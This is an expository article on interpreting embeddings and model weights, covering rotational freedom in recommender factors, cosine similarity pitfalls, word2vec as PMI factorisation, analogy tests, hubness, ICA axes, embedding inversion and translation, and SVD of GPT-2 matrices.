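The penalty narrows the choice of axes. Suppose R divides the users' first axis by 10 and multiplies the films' first axis by 10. Joe becomes (0.06, 0.2) and *Titanic* becomes (10, 1), and their dot product is still 0.8. But the squared entry for *Titanic* on that axis rises from 1 to 100, while Joe's falls only from 0.36 to 0.0036. If films contribute F to the penalty on an axis and users contribute U, multiplying the films' axis by *c* and dividing the users' axis by *c* changes the total to *c*²F + U/*c*². This total is smallest when the two contributions are equal, so the penalty fixes the scale of every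 axis.

The penalty can't settle the direction of the axes, because a rotation leaves all lengths unchanged. Any invertible matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (counting mirror images as rotations), so once the penalty rules out stretches, only rotations remain. *Generalized Low Rank Models* (2014) states that, for complete tables, any invertible matrix gives another solution without the penalty, but only length-preserving matrices do with it. With 50 factors, choosing a rotation still means choosing 1,225 numbers. *Exponential Convergence of CAVI for Bayesian PCA* (2025) proves that rotations also remain in a related probabilistic model when the penalty is the same on every axis. Unequal penalties would remove them, but then the designer's choice of penalties would help determine the axes.

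*Kill Bill* and *Natural Born Killers*, which Koren and colleagues called arty films that play off violent themes, are at the top left of the map of films, and *The Sound of Music* is at the bottom right. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, one runs from arty violence to wholesome family entertainment, and the other from lowbrow mainstream films to serious independent ones. These names are about as good as the originals, and the predictions are identical. Applying the textbook SVD to the finished table of predictions, which has no gaps, gives a definite first axis, but it picks that axis by size and not by meaning.

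### Testing a name

All four names could still describe the films accurately, but it would be a mistake to treat any of them as naming something the model keeps separate. A name can describe a direction in the space whether or not an axis points that way, and researchers can test the name against data that were not used to fit the model.

Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, ran such a test on 20 million ratings from the film site MovieLens. They fitted vectors of 50 numbers to the ratings alone. They then took 164 common tags that users had given films and looked for a direction in the film space for each tag. The direction for "violent", for example, should put films that a user tagged as violent further along than films the same user gave only other tags. On tags held back from this search, the best methods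 ordered about 80% of such pairs correctly, compared with about half for a random direction.

This is much better evidence than a plausible map, since the directions could have failed. It also holds after a change of axes, because one can always transform the direction along with the film vectors so that the films stay in the same order. But the angle between the directions for, say, "violent" and "funny" can change, so a right angle isn't enough to show that the model treats two concepts as unrelated.

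In simulated data, where Göpfert and colleagues knew how much of each property every film had, the directions ordered 97% of tagged pairs correctly, but their ranking of all films had a correlation of only 0.67 with the true one. Predicting where people will apply a tag is evidently easier than measuring the property behind it. A straight direction also can't represent a taste for moderately violent films, because the dot product can only rise or fall steadily along it. And if "funny" means slapstick to one viewer and dry political satire to another, a single direction will suit neither very well.

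Some tags don't match any direction well. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) trained film recommenders on viewing choices alone, then used a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each user's vector from a few directions in a large learned list. They labelled the directions with tags afterwards. Tags such as "Quentin Tarantino" and "James Bond" matched a fairly small set of directions, while "boring" was spread over many. This makes sense, because people who like one Tarantino film often choose another, but few people choose films because they are boring.

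### When nearness is arbitrary too

Rotating the axes doesn't change which films are close together, so we could compare films without naming the axes. But rotation can change the apparent reason two films are close. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, choose axes by independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. They then interpret the cosine of two vectors as a sum with one term for each axis. These terms depend on the choice of axes, so they are only as meaningful as the axes are. If film B has the vector (1, −1), its cosine with *Titanic*, (1, 1), is 0, the sum of 0.5 for agreement on the first axis and −0.5 for disagreement on the second. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, both terms are 0, and the films appear unrelated on each axis.

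Stretching an axis changes the cosine between films. If we multiply the first film axis by 10 and divide the first user axis by 10, *Titanic* becomes (10, 1) and film B becomes (10, −1). Their cosine rises from 0 to 99/101, or about 0.98, but the predicted ratings don't change. If we divide the film axis by 10 instead, and multiply the user axis by 10, the cosine becomes −0.98. Stretching can also change which film is closest to *Titanic*. A film C at (0, 1) starts out closer than film B, with a cosine of 0.71, but after the first stretch its cosine is only 0.10.

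The penalty that Koren and colleagues used rules out these stretches, but other common penalties don't. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, compared two training objectives for a model that starts from a complete table X of which users chose which films. A matrix A turns each user's choices into a user vector, and the rows of B are the film vectors. The objectives are

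1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first penalises only the product of A and B, which stretching doesn't change, so the cosines between films are not determined. The second penalises the user and film vectors separately, like the formula of Koren and colleagues, and leaves only rotations. Steck and colleagues noted that the first often predicts new data better. A company that picks its model by accuracy may therefore end up with the one whose cosines are arbitrary.

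They also found that, in the extreme case where the model has as many factors as there are films, one stretch allowed by the first objective makes all the film vectors orthogonal. Every film is then similar only to itself, but the recommendations are equally good. For a more realistic case, they simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups and trained models with 50 factors. Three moderate choices of scale under the first objective gave very different patterns of similarity between items. They compared these patterns by eye, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people are misled in practice.

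The second objective gives a unique answer, but not necessarily a good one. Its solution takes the film directions from the SVD of X and multiplies each by √(σ − λ), where σ is the direction's singular value and λ is the strength of the penalty. It drops directions for which σ is less than λ. People normally choose λ to improve predictions, but it also affects which films count as similar. Steck and colleagues say it is an open question whether this scaling gives the best measure of similarity in meaning.

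They proposed three remedies. The first is to train the model on cosines. The second is to compare rows of the predicted table XABᵀ instead of the latent vectors, because stretching can't affect those rows. The third is to correct for the popularity of items before or during training, since normalising the vectors only afterwards can make the similarities noticeably worse.

### Replies from 2026

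*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argued that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine, and that keeping all item vectors at length 1 during training fixes it. This position is closer to the original paper's than the title suggests, since Steck and colleagues also said that the cosine itself was not the cause.

Bouhsine's proof that unit length removes the freedom to stretch has a gap, because stretching one axis can offset shrinking another. At length 1, *Titanic* and film B are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first axis by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both films still have length 1, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.5. Including film C rules out this rescaling, because film C's length would shrink to 0.71. In general, a model with *k* factors needs *k*(*k* + 1)/2 sufficiently varied films to leave only rotations,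 or 1,275 films for 50 factors. A large catalogue should meet this condition, so the advice is sound in practice.

The same freedom exists wherever one layer of a neural network passes a vector to a layer that multiplies it by a matrix. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, transformed the last hidden vectors of a small network that recognises handwritten digits and adjusted the next matrix to compensate. All the predictions stayed the same, but the cosines changed by an average of 0.13. Cain reports that roughly 28% of nearest neighbours changed, which overstates the effect because the remaining 72% is the number of neighbours shared by the two lists divided by the number that appear on either list. About 8.4 of each image's 10 nearest neighbours stayed. Cain also chose the transformation by hand, so the experiment shows what is possible but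 not how much two ordinary training runs would differ.

Cain suggests a convention of rescaling the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction before taking cosines. The cosines are then the same whichever version of the network one starts from. But a direction that accounts for very little of the variation then counts as much as one that accounts for most of it, which may not be what someone comparing films wants.

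In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Ai (2026) proposes replacing the cosine with a measure that gives a perfect score to any two vectors whose entries rank in the same order. Ai found that it matched human judgements of sentence similarity better than the cosine on 11 embedding models. But the order of the entries depends on the axes. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 2) both have their larger entry first, but a rotation of 20 degrees turns them into (0.94, 0.34) and (2.14, 2.91), and the second now has its larger entry last. In a film model that doesn't fix the rotation of its axes, the measured similarity of two films would depend on an arbitrary choice of rotation, even where the cosine is well defined.

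## Word and sentence embeddings

The film models learned from the ratings that existed and ignored the empty cells. Word embeddings come from a much larger table, which records how often each word appears near each other word. Word2vec, the best-known program for learning them, was released by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues in 2013. It doesn't build the table explicitly, but learns by distinguishing pairs of words that appear near each other in text from random pairs.

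### How word2vec learns

word2vec goes through a text and pairs each word with its contexts, the words a few places to its left and right. In "the mechanic repaired the car engine", with a window of two places on either side, the contexts of *car* are *repaired*, *the* and *engine*. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the word in the middle and one for when it is a context. The program takes the dot product *x* of a word vector and a context vector and turns it into a probability with the function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. The result is its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the text.

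For each real pair, the program also draws *k* random contexts, picking common words more often, and pairs them with the same word. It then adjusts the vectors to increase

log σ(*w*·*c*) + *k* × (average of log σ(−*w*·*r*))

where *w* is the word's vector, *c* is the real context's vector and *r* is a random context's vector. The first term grows when real pairs get high probabilities, and the second when random pairs get low ones. Without the second term, the program could succeed by making every dot product enormous. The method's full name is skip-gram with negative sampling. After training, people usually keep the word vectors and throw the context vectors away.

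### The table behind the vectors

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which table has these dot products as its entries. Suppose a text contains a million pairs, of which 1,000 have *car* as the word, 2,000 have *engine* as the context, and 40 have both. By chance, we would expect *car* and *engine* to occur together 1,000 × 2,000/1,000,000 = 2 times. With *k* = 5, the program draws 5,000 random contexts for *car*, and about 10 of them are *engine*. The pair therefore appears about 50 times in training, and 40 of those are real, so the best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is 0.8. The best dot product is log 4, or about 1.39, because σ(log 4) = 0.8.

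In general, e raised to the best dot product equals the number of real occurrences divided by the number of random ones. Writing #(*w*,*c*) for the count of a pair, #(*w*) and #(*c*) for the counts of the word and the context, and |*D*| for the number of pairs in the text, this gives

*w*·*c* = log[ #(*w*,*c*) × |*D*| / (#(*w*) × #(*c*)) ] − log *k* = PMI(*w*,*c*) − log *k*

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often a pair occurs than chance would predict. For *car* and *engine* it is log 20, and log 20 − log 5 is again log 4. Language researchers computed tables of PMI directly from counts long before word2vec, which turned out to factorise the same kind of table.

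The result requires that each dot product can take its best value independently of the others. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) notes that the proof assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words or contexts, although later work has relaxed this. In their experiments on Wikipedia, Levy and Goldberg had 189,533 words and vectors of at most 1,000 numbers. With so few dimensions, some dot products have to be wrong, and word2vec's objective, unlike the SVD's, penalizes errors on frequent pairs more heavily. The SVD also can't use the PMI table directly, because most pairs never occur and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Levy and Goldberg therefore subtracted log *k* from the table, set the negative cells to zero, and decomposed the result.

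The resulting vectors did poorly on word2vec's training objective. With *k* = 15, they missed the best possible value by about 265%, compared with 6% to 8% for word2vec. Yet they were at least as good for judging which words are similar, so a better value of the objective did not make vectors more useful for that task. word2vec remained better at analogies, which Levy and Goldberg thought might be due to the extra weight it gives frequent pairs. They also found that multiplying the directions by the square roots of the singular values, instead of the singular values themselves, made the SVD vectors work much better, but they had no theoretical explanation for this.

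The word2vec objective depends only on dot products between word vectors and context vectors, so, like a film model without a penalty, it does not determine the axes. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to models that predict the next token and treats concepts as directions that emerge from the statistics of the training text.

### Neighbours and analogies

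The simplest way to translate a vector in a word space into words is to list the words whose vectors have the highest cosines to it. This works for any vector in the space, including the difference between two word vectors, which is used in analogies. If *woman* − *man* is about the same vector as *queen* − *king*, we can call that direction "female", and *king* − *man* + *woman* should be near *queen*.

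The PMI table gives a reason to expect this. Suppose *gown* makes up four times as large a share of the contexts of *queen* as of *king*, and likewise for *woman* and *man*. Then the entry for *gown* is log 4 higher in the row for *queen* than in the row for *king*, and log 4 higher in the row for *woman* than in the row for *man*. If the ratios matched like this for every context, the row for *queen* would be exactly *king* − *man* + *woman*. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model that reproduces this pattern and several earlier observations about it. Analogies already appear in the few largest directions of the co-occurrence table, and they are stronger with logarithms than without. They also persist after all the word pairs for a relation are removed from the text, so the direction doesn't depend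 on sentences that mention kings and queens together.

However, the usual test of analogies makes the pattern look cleaner than it is. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, used a standard set of problems in 14 categories, such as capitals and their countries or singulars and plurals. When any word could be the answer, the word nearest to the computed point was the starting word (*king* in the example) in 93% of cases and the word added to it (*woman*) in another 5%. The method as people usually describe it therefore gets at most 2% of the problems right. Most studies exclude the three input words, which raised accuracy to 60% in one set of word2vec vectors. Linzen granted that a person would rule out those words too, but pointed out that excluding them makes the score weaker evidence about how the vectors are arranged.

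He measured how much weaker by leaving out parts of the calculation. Taking the starting word's nearest neighbour and ignoring the other two words got 70% of the plurals right, because *bananas* is already close to *banana*. Moving in the opposite direction to the analogy still got 45% right. Over all categories, the nearest neighbour alone scored about 24%, so the analogy does add something, but a good part of the 60% doesn't depend on it.

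If the offset is consistent, reversing the problems should make no difference. But reversing them lowered accuracy from 69% to 17% for US cities and states, which is perhaps unsurprising, since a state has many cities. Accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, even though each country has only one. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared the vectors with people's judgements of how similar two relations are. The vectors matched these judgements better for some relations than others, and the researchers argued that part of the mismatch comes from geometric constraints that apply in any vector space.

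### Words that are near everything

Nearest neighbours have another weakness, which gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a software package for measuring the problem, defines hubs as items that appear unusually often among the nearest neighbours of others, and antihubs as items that never do. It also mentions odd music recommendations as a result. If the same word is the closest match for thousands of unrelated vectors, it is little help in interpreting any one of them.

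Hubs arise partly because distances become more alike in high dimensions. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with random points whose coordinates follow a bell curve. With 300 dimensions, most of 10,000 distances between points are around 25, and none is below 20. Every point still has a nearest neighbour, but a little noise can change which one it is. Hubs also arise because items close to the average of the data tend to be the nearest neighbours of many others, as *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) explains. In the example with 300 dimensions, a point exactly at the average would be about 17 away from a typical point, which is less than any of the 10,000 distances. It would be the nearest neighbour of almost every point without being especially similar to any of them.

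Real embeddings show the same effect. *GICDM* (2026) measured it for several image models. In the least affected model, which had vectors of 1,024 numbers, the most frequent 1% of images appeared in lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% of images appeared in no list at all. Without hubs, one would expect the most frequent 1% to appear a little over twice as often as average, and less than 1% of images to appear in no list. We can't use these image figures to judge how bad the problem is in a particular word space, but we can easily check by counting how often each word appears in other words' lists. According to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), hubs can also bring irrelevant passages into systems that look up documents for a language model to use in its answers.

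### Spotting the intruder

Researchers can describe a whole vector by its nearest neighbours. To interpret its entries one by one, they need axes that are meaningful, and they need to test this without relying on their own impressions.

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) devised such a test for topic models. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of word probabilities. As Mayhew (2013) explains in slides on the paper, the researchers take the five most probable words of a topic, add a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, shuffle the six and ask people to find the one that doesn't belong. In *windows, microsoft, hamster, linux, unix, os*, nearly everyone should pick *hamster*. The score for a topic is the share of people who pick the added word. If the five words have no common theme, people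 can only guess, and about one in six will be right.

This lets the test measure how meaningful a model's topics are separately from how well the model predicts text, which researchers had tended to treat as the same thing. The standard measure of a topic model was the probability it assigned to documents it had not seen in training. Chang and colleagues found that models with better scores on this measure could have less meaningful topics. Improving a model's predictions therefore doesn't guarantee that its topics become easier to read, and may make them harder to read.

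The test uses only the top five words, so a topic can pass even if its sixth word is unrelated to the theme.

### Axes from independent components

One way to make the axes readable is to restrict the numbers in the vectors. In 2012 Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell proposed word vectors that are non-negative and sparse, meaning that most entries are zero. Each word then has only a few properties, and they can't cancel each other. The restriction also rules out most rotations of the axes. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the vector (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), which is neither sparse nor non-negative. Other researchers chose the axes in advance, for example by running each one between a pair of opposites. These axes are readable by design, but they cover only the properties that the researchers thought to include.

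Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, looked instead for axes already present in ordinary word vectors. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which has three steps:

1. Subtract the average vector and find the directions in which the vectors vary most. This is principal component analysis (PCA), which is the SVD applied to centred data.
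2. Rescale these directions so that the vectors vary equally in all of them.
3. Rotate the axes until the numbers on each one are as statistically independent as possible of the numbers on the others.

The second step deliberately creates a tie like the one in the table of *car*, *truck* and *flower*, where the SVD does not determine which set of axes to use. ICA then selects axes by the shape of their distributions. A mixture of independent quantities is closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves are, so ICA selects the axes whose distributions are least like one. Suppose "has to do with cars" is true of one word in a hundred. Excess kurtosis, a common measure of how much rare, large values dominate a distribution, is 0 for a bell curve and about 95 for this property. It is about 47 on an axis halfway between this property and another independent one of the same kind, so ICA selects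 the unmixed axis.

Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA to 300-dimensional word2vec vectors and named each axis after its top word. The top words on one axis were *dishes*, *meat* and *noodles*, and on another *cars*, *car* and *ferrari*. *Ferrari* had large values on the *cars* and *italian* axes, and *kurosawa* on *film* and *japanese*. In a version of the intruder test without human judges, ICA scored 1.57, compared with 1.26 for varimax and 1.13 for PCA. The score compares the intruder's distance from the top words with the distances among the top words, so it shows that the words on an ICA axis lie close together, but not that a person would see what they have in common.

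Comparing languages gives a better reason to take the axes seriously, because it resembles the check Eckart and Young suggested in 1936, which was to decompose two separate tables. Yamagiwa and colleagues took word vectors that other researchers had trained separately on English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, and ran ICA on each language separately. They used translated words only afterwards, to match the axes. All seven languages had axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. Pairing the best-matching axes makes any method look somewhat consistent, but PCA axes paired the same way matched much less well. The results were similar for BERT, an early transformer whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, and partly similar for models trained on images.

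The axes were not similar enough to translate individual words reliably. When the researchers matched each English word to the foreign word with the closest values on the matched axes, they found the right translation 19% of the time, and 43% with vectors that others had already aligned across languages. The corresponding figures were about 1% and 2% for PCA, and reached 85% and 79% for methods that learn from known translations. Yamagiwa and colleagues described ICA as comparable to such methods, but this was true only for a method restricted to rotations, and only after they had scrambled the vectors with random rotations and rescalings. So the languages seem to share broad themes, but much of what distinguishes one plant or one ship from another is either missing from the shared axes or in a different place on them.

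ICA also can't find more axes than the vectors have dimensions, and 300 is a small number of properties for a whole vocabulary. Recent work has mostly turned to sparse autoencoders, which can learn many more directions. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained one on the 1,024-number embeddings of 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. It learned 12,288 directions and rebuilt each embedding from 32 of them, leaving less than 8% of the variance unexplained, although this doesn't test whether people can name the directions. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) used the same approach to interpret both the vectors and search results. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) built readable embeddings from a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's activations instead of on finished text embeddings.

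### Getting the text back

A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence or passage. Companies store large numbers of them in databases so that software can search by meaning. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that short texts can often be recovered from their embeddings, which many people had assumed was impossible.

Vec2Text reconstructs a text from its embedding by guessing and correcting. One language model, trained on many pairs of texts and embeddings, writes a first guess from the embedding alone. The program embeds this guess with the original embedding model and compares the result with the target embedding. A second language model receives both embeddings, their difference and the text of the guess, and writes a better guess. The program repeats this correction for up to 50 rounds. In the strongest version,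 it keeps several candidates in each round and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to the target. The program has to run the embedding model but doesn't need access to its internals.

| Embedding model | Average length of text | Method | Texts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | first guess only | 0% |
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 50 rounds, one candidate | 40.6% |
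| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 50 rounds, several candidates | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 tokens | 50 rounds, several candidates | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 tokens | 50 rounds, several candidates | 8.0% |

The drop at 81 tokens is steep, but the recovered texts still contained most of the right words, and their embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with those of the originals. Vec2Text exactly recovered 26% of clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, and 89% of the patients' full names, which were invented for the test.

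A GTR-base embedding has plenty of room for a text of 32 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the text takes about 480 bits, while the embedding's 768 numbers hold more than 12,000 bits even at low precision. The wording seems to be in the fine detail of the vector. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to the vectors, search quality fell by only 2%, but BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words the recovered text shares with the original, fell to 13% of its earlier value. An attacker who trained on noisy vectors might recover the text more accurately.

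The recovery rate also depends heavily on the set-up. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted Vec2Text to two newer commercial models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds and one candidate. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health instructions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, but only 11.1% and 14.8% with GTR-base, the model in the 92% result. They suggested that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have helped with the health questions. If so, the language model can fill in some of the words from common phrasing, and only the rest have to come from the embedding.

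Even perfect recovery of the text would not explain the vector's coordinates. As with document search, rotating every embedding in the database would not change the results, because Vec2Text could undo the rotation in its first step. Recovery also reveals only the input, so someone who already had the text would learn nothing new about the vector. It doesn't show which properties of the sentence the embedding model gives the most weight, or why a search ranks one passage above another.

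### From one space to another

Researchers can match vectors from two embedding models even without knowing what any of the texts say. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a million embeddings from each of two models, with no texts in common. Their method, vec2vec, learns to map vectors from either model into a shared space, and from there into the other model's space.

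During training, another network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that pass as genuine. This isn't enough, because a translator could turn the vectors of texts about cars into genuine-looking vectors for texts about flowers. Jha and colleagues therefore also required a vector to return to its starting point when translated there and back, and the dot products between vectors to stay roughly the same after translation. When they removed either requirement, the share of texts correctly matched fell from 91% to 0% for the pair of models they tested.

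They measured this by translating the embedding of a text and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 embeddings in the other space belonged to the same text. It did for 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the pair of models. Some of the perfect scores mean little, because three of the models were derived from BERT and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. But between unrelated models, untranslated vectors did no better than chance. So different models arrange texts in much the same way relative to each other, even though their axes don't correspond. The average cosine between translated and true vectors was a poor guide to the share of correct matches. For the pair with 91% correct matches, it was 0.75, but a competing method reached 0.70 without matching any texts correctly.

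Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Translation was much less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, the share of correct matches ranged from 1% to 100%. For CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, the share was at most 35% when translating into its space and 72% when translating out of it.

Jha and colleagues got words out of the shared space without naming its axes, by passing the translated vectors to a program that reconstructs text from embeddings. They tested this on 50 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. For the best pairs of embedding models, a language model judged that the output revealed something about the original email in up to 80% of cases. The standard was fairly lenient. For an email to John listing the day's trades, the output included "future transactions may await John G".

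## Singular vectors of transformer weights

A trained word2vec model is just a list of vectors, but most of a transformer's learned numbers are in the matrices that turn one vector into the next. In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, of the AI company Conjecture, applied the SVD to these matrices in OpenAI's GPT-2 models. They reported that most of the leading singular vectors match a recognisable group of words. If that is right, people can learn something about what a model does from its weights, without running it on any text.

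### Reading along one direction and writing along another

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The attention part consists of several heads. For each position, a head uses its query-key matrix to compute weights for that position and the earlier ones, then adds up their vectors using those weights. It multiplies the sum by its value-output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

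In GPT-2 medium, the model that Millidge and Black studied most closely, the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions. The value-output matrix has 1,024 rows and columns, but its rank is at most 64, because it is the product of two thinner matrices that pass everything through 64 numbers. If *x* is the weighted sum of vectors, the head's output is

σ₁(*x*·*r*₁)*w*₁ + σ₂(*x*·*r*₂)*w*₂ + … + σ₆₄(*x*·*r*₆₄)*w*₆₄

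where each σ is a singular value, each *r* an input direction and each *w* an output direction. If *x*·*r*₁ is 2 and σ₁ is 3, the head adds 6*w*₁ to the stream. The head therefore reads along *r*₁ and writes along *w*₁. Both directions are the same for every text, and only the dot product changes.

The feed-forward part has an input matrix that turns the 1,024 numbers into 4,096, a nonlinear function that changes each of these separately, and an output matrix that turns them back into 1,024. Only one side of each matrix has the dimensions of the residual stream, so we can compare words with the directions the input matrix reads and the directions the output matrix writes, but not with directions in the 4,096-dimensional space between them.

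### From a direction to a list of tokens

The token scores from the unembedding matrix are also called logits. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This makes some sense because every layer adds to the same stream, but it works less well in early layers, and later methods are meant to correct for that. Researchers can use the logit lens to find the layer at which the right answer first gets the highest score.

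Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this projection from activations to all the weights. Projecting a value-output matrix gives a table with a row and a column for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. Each entry estimates how much attending to the row's token raises the score of the column's token. The researchers ignored biases. They also ignored layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part of a layer uses it, arguing that this changes only the vector's length.

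Dar and colleagues also had to compromise on the projection. A ranking of 50,000 tokens is too long to read, so people look at the top few. With an exact inverse of the embedding matrix, the top few tokens did not represent the whole vector well, so they used the matrix's transpose, which is only an approximate inverse but gives better short lists.

Projecting onto the vocabulary has the advantage of not depending on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream. If we rotate the stream, the weights and the unembedding matrix rotate together, and every token keeps its score. A film model has no equivalent of this vocabulary. Dar and colleagues used the projection to compare two BERT models trained from different random starts, and found that each layer of one aligned well with the same layer of the other. They also used it to transfer weights from a model trained to classify film reviews as positive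 or negative into a model without that training. In 30% of attempts, the result reached 70% accuracy with no further training. The projection evidently preserves some of what the weights do, but it isn't a reliable way to copy that behavior between models.

Millidge and Black combined the projection with the SVD:

1. Decompose a weight matrix.
2. Take a singular vector from the side that has the dimensions of the residual stream.
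3. Multiply it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token.
4. List the tokens with the highest scores, and those with the lowest, since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.
5. Judge whether the tokens share a theme. In their own ratings, about 70–80% of the tokens had to fit, and a list with two clear themes failed.

### Readable and unreadable lists

Many heads in the later layers of GPT-2 medium gave very clear lists. In one head in layer 22, different directions corresponded to writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. A head in layer 19 was generally about law, with directions for lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. Another head in layer 22 had no overall subject, but it had directions for cold weather, rain, dogs and the undead, and one with *fire* words at one end and *ice* words at the other.

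Other directions in the same layer corresponded to patterns of punctuation, or to nothing recognisable. The first singular vector of a matrix usually separated the most frequent tokens from the least frequent. Brown, who applied the SVD to image-recognition networks, also found the top direction consistently harder to interpret than the others. In one network, it tended to correspond to a texture, like fur or hair, that many kinds of image share. The top direction in a matrix is often the most general, and we can learn little from it about what distinguishes one input from another.

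To measure how many lists were readable, Millidge and Black rated those for the top 40 directions of each feed-forward input matrix in GPT-2 medium. Rating all 960 lists took about six hours. The readable share rose almost steadily with depth. Most lists before about layer 5 were unreadable, but in the later layers they estimated that about 70–80% of the top 50 directions were readable. Within a matrix, the readable directions were mostly in the middle of this range, and few were readable by about the hundredth direction.

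GPT-3 then proposed a theme for each of the top 30 directions in both feed-forward matrices of three GPT-2 models, and a second GPT-3 prompt was used to check the answers. The share of directions rated readable often rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones. But GPT-3 rated the first direction about as readable as the thirtieth, which contradicts the human ratings. It also tended to invent themes for meaningless lists of tokens, so its percentages are probably too high.

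The human standard was uncertain too. One list given to GPT-3 as an example with no shared meaning included *total*, *sole*, *complete*, *all*, *identical* and *unconditional*, but it isn't hard to see a theme in these words. An intruder test like the one for topic models would have been more convincing, because the judge doesn't have to say whether a theme exists.

The results for value-output matrices are examples and impressions, with no percentages. Their directions seemed to become less readable after about the first 30, while those of feed-forward matrices stayed readable for longer. Query-key matrices were much harder to interpret, perhaps because they often match tokens by position or grammar, which a list of words can't show.

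### What random directions give

Millidge and Black applied their procedure to matrices of random numbers to check whether any direction would produce a list with a theme, and the themes disappeared. Any direction might have produced one because the rows of the unembedding matrix for *dog*, *dogs* and *puppy* are close together, so a direction that gives one of them a high score gives the others fairly high scores as well.

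Comparing trained weights with a random matrix shows that their directions are more readable than noise, but not how much of that readability comes from the vocabulary. A random matrix favours no direction, whereas the rows of a trained unembedding matrix vary much more along some directions than others, and those main directions may well be readable themselves. As one reader of the post pointed out, latent semantic analysis finds readable directions in a table of word counts, which does no processing. A layer that wrote along the vocabulary's main directions would produce readable lists of tokens whatever it did with them. A fairer control would use random mixtures of those directions.

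Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested whether a model uses singular directions more than random ones. They ran Google's Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text and measured how much more of each layer's squared output lay along a given direction than along a random one. In the layers they list, the leading singular vectors of the feed-forward output matrix exceeded the random share by an average of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. A random direction would get about 0.04% of the squared output, because the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions.

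They got much higher averages, 11% to 17% in most layers, by cutting the matrix into blocks of columns and decomposing each block separately. They concluded that a single SVD summarises the matrix poorly. However, their default settings give 36 directions, which could average at most 1/36, or 2.8%, if they were orthogonal. The directions from different blocks must therefore overlap heavily, so the higher average partly comes from counting the same output several times.

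### How stable the directions are

A reader raised a different objection after looking at the plot of singular values for one value-output matrix, and thought that many of them were nearly equal. If so, a little noise in the weights would mix the corresponding singular vectors, as with *flower* and the two vehicle words.

Millidge replied that the plot was misleading because it included the near-zero singular values beyond the 64th, and the steep drop to them made the first 64 look flat. A new plot of only the first 64 showed a roughly exponential decline to about 0.6, with no values close enough to their neighbours to make instability likely.

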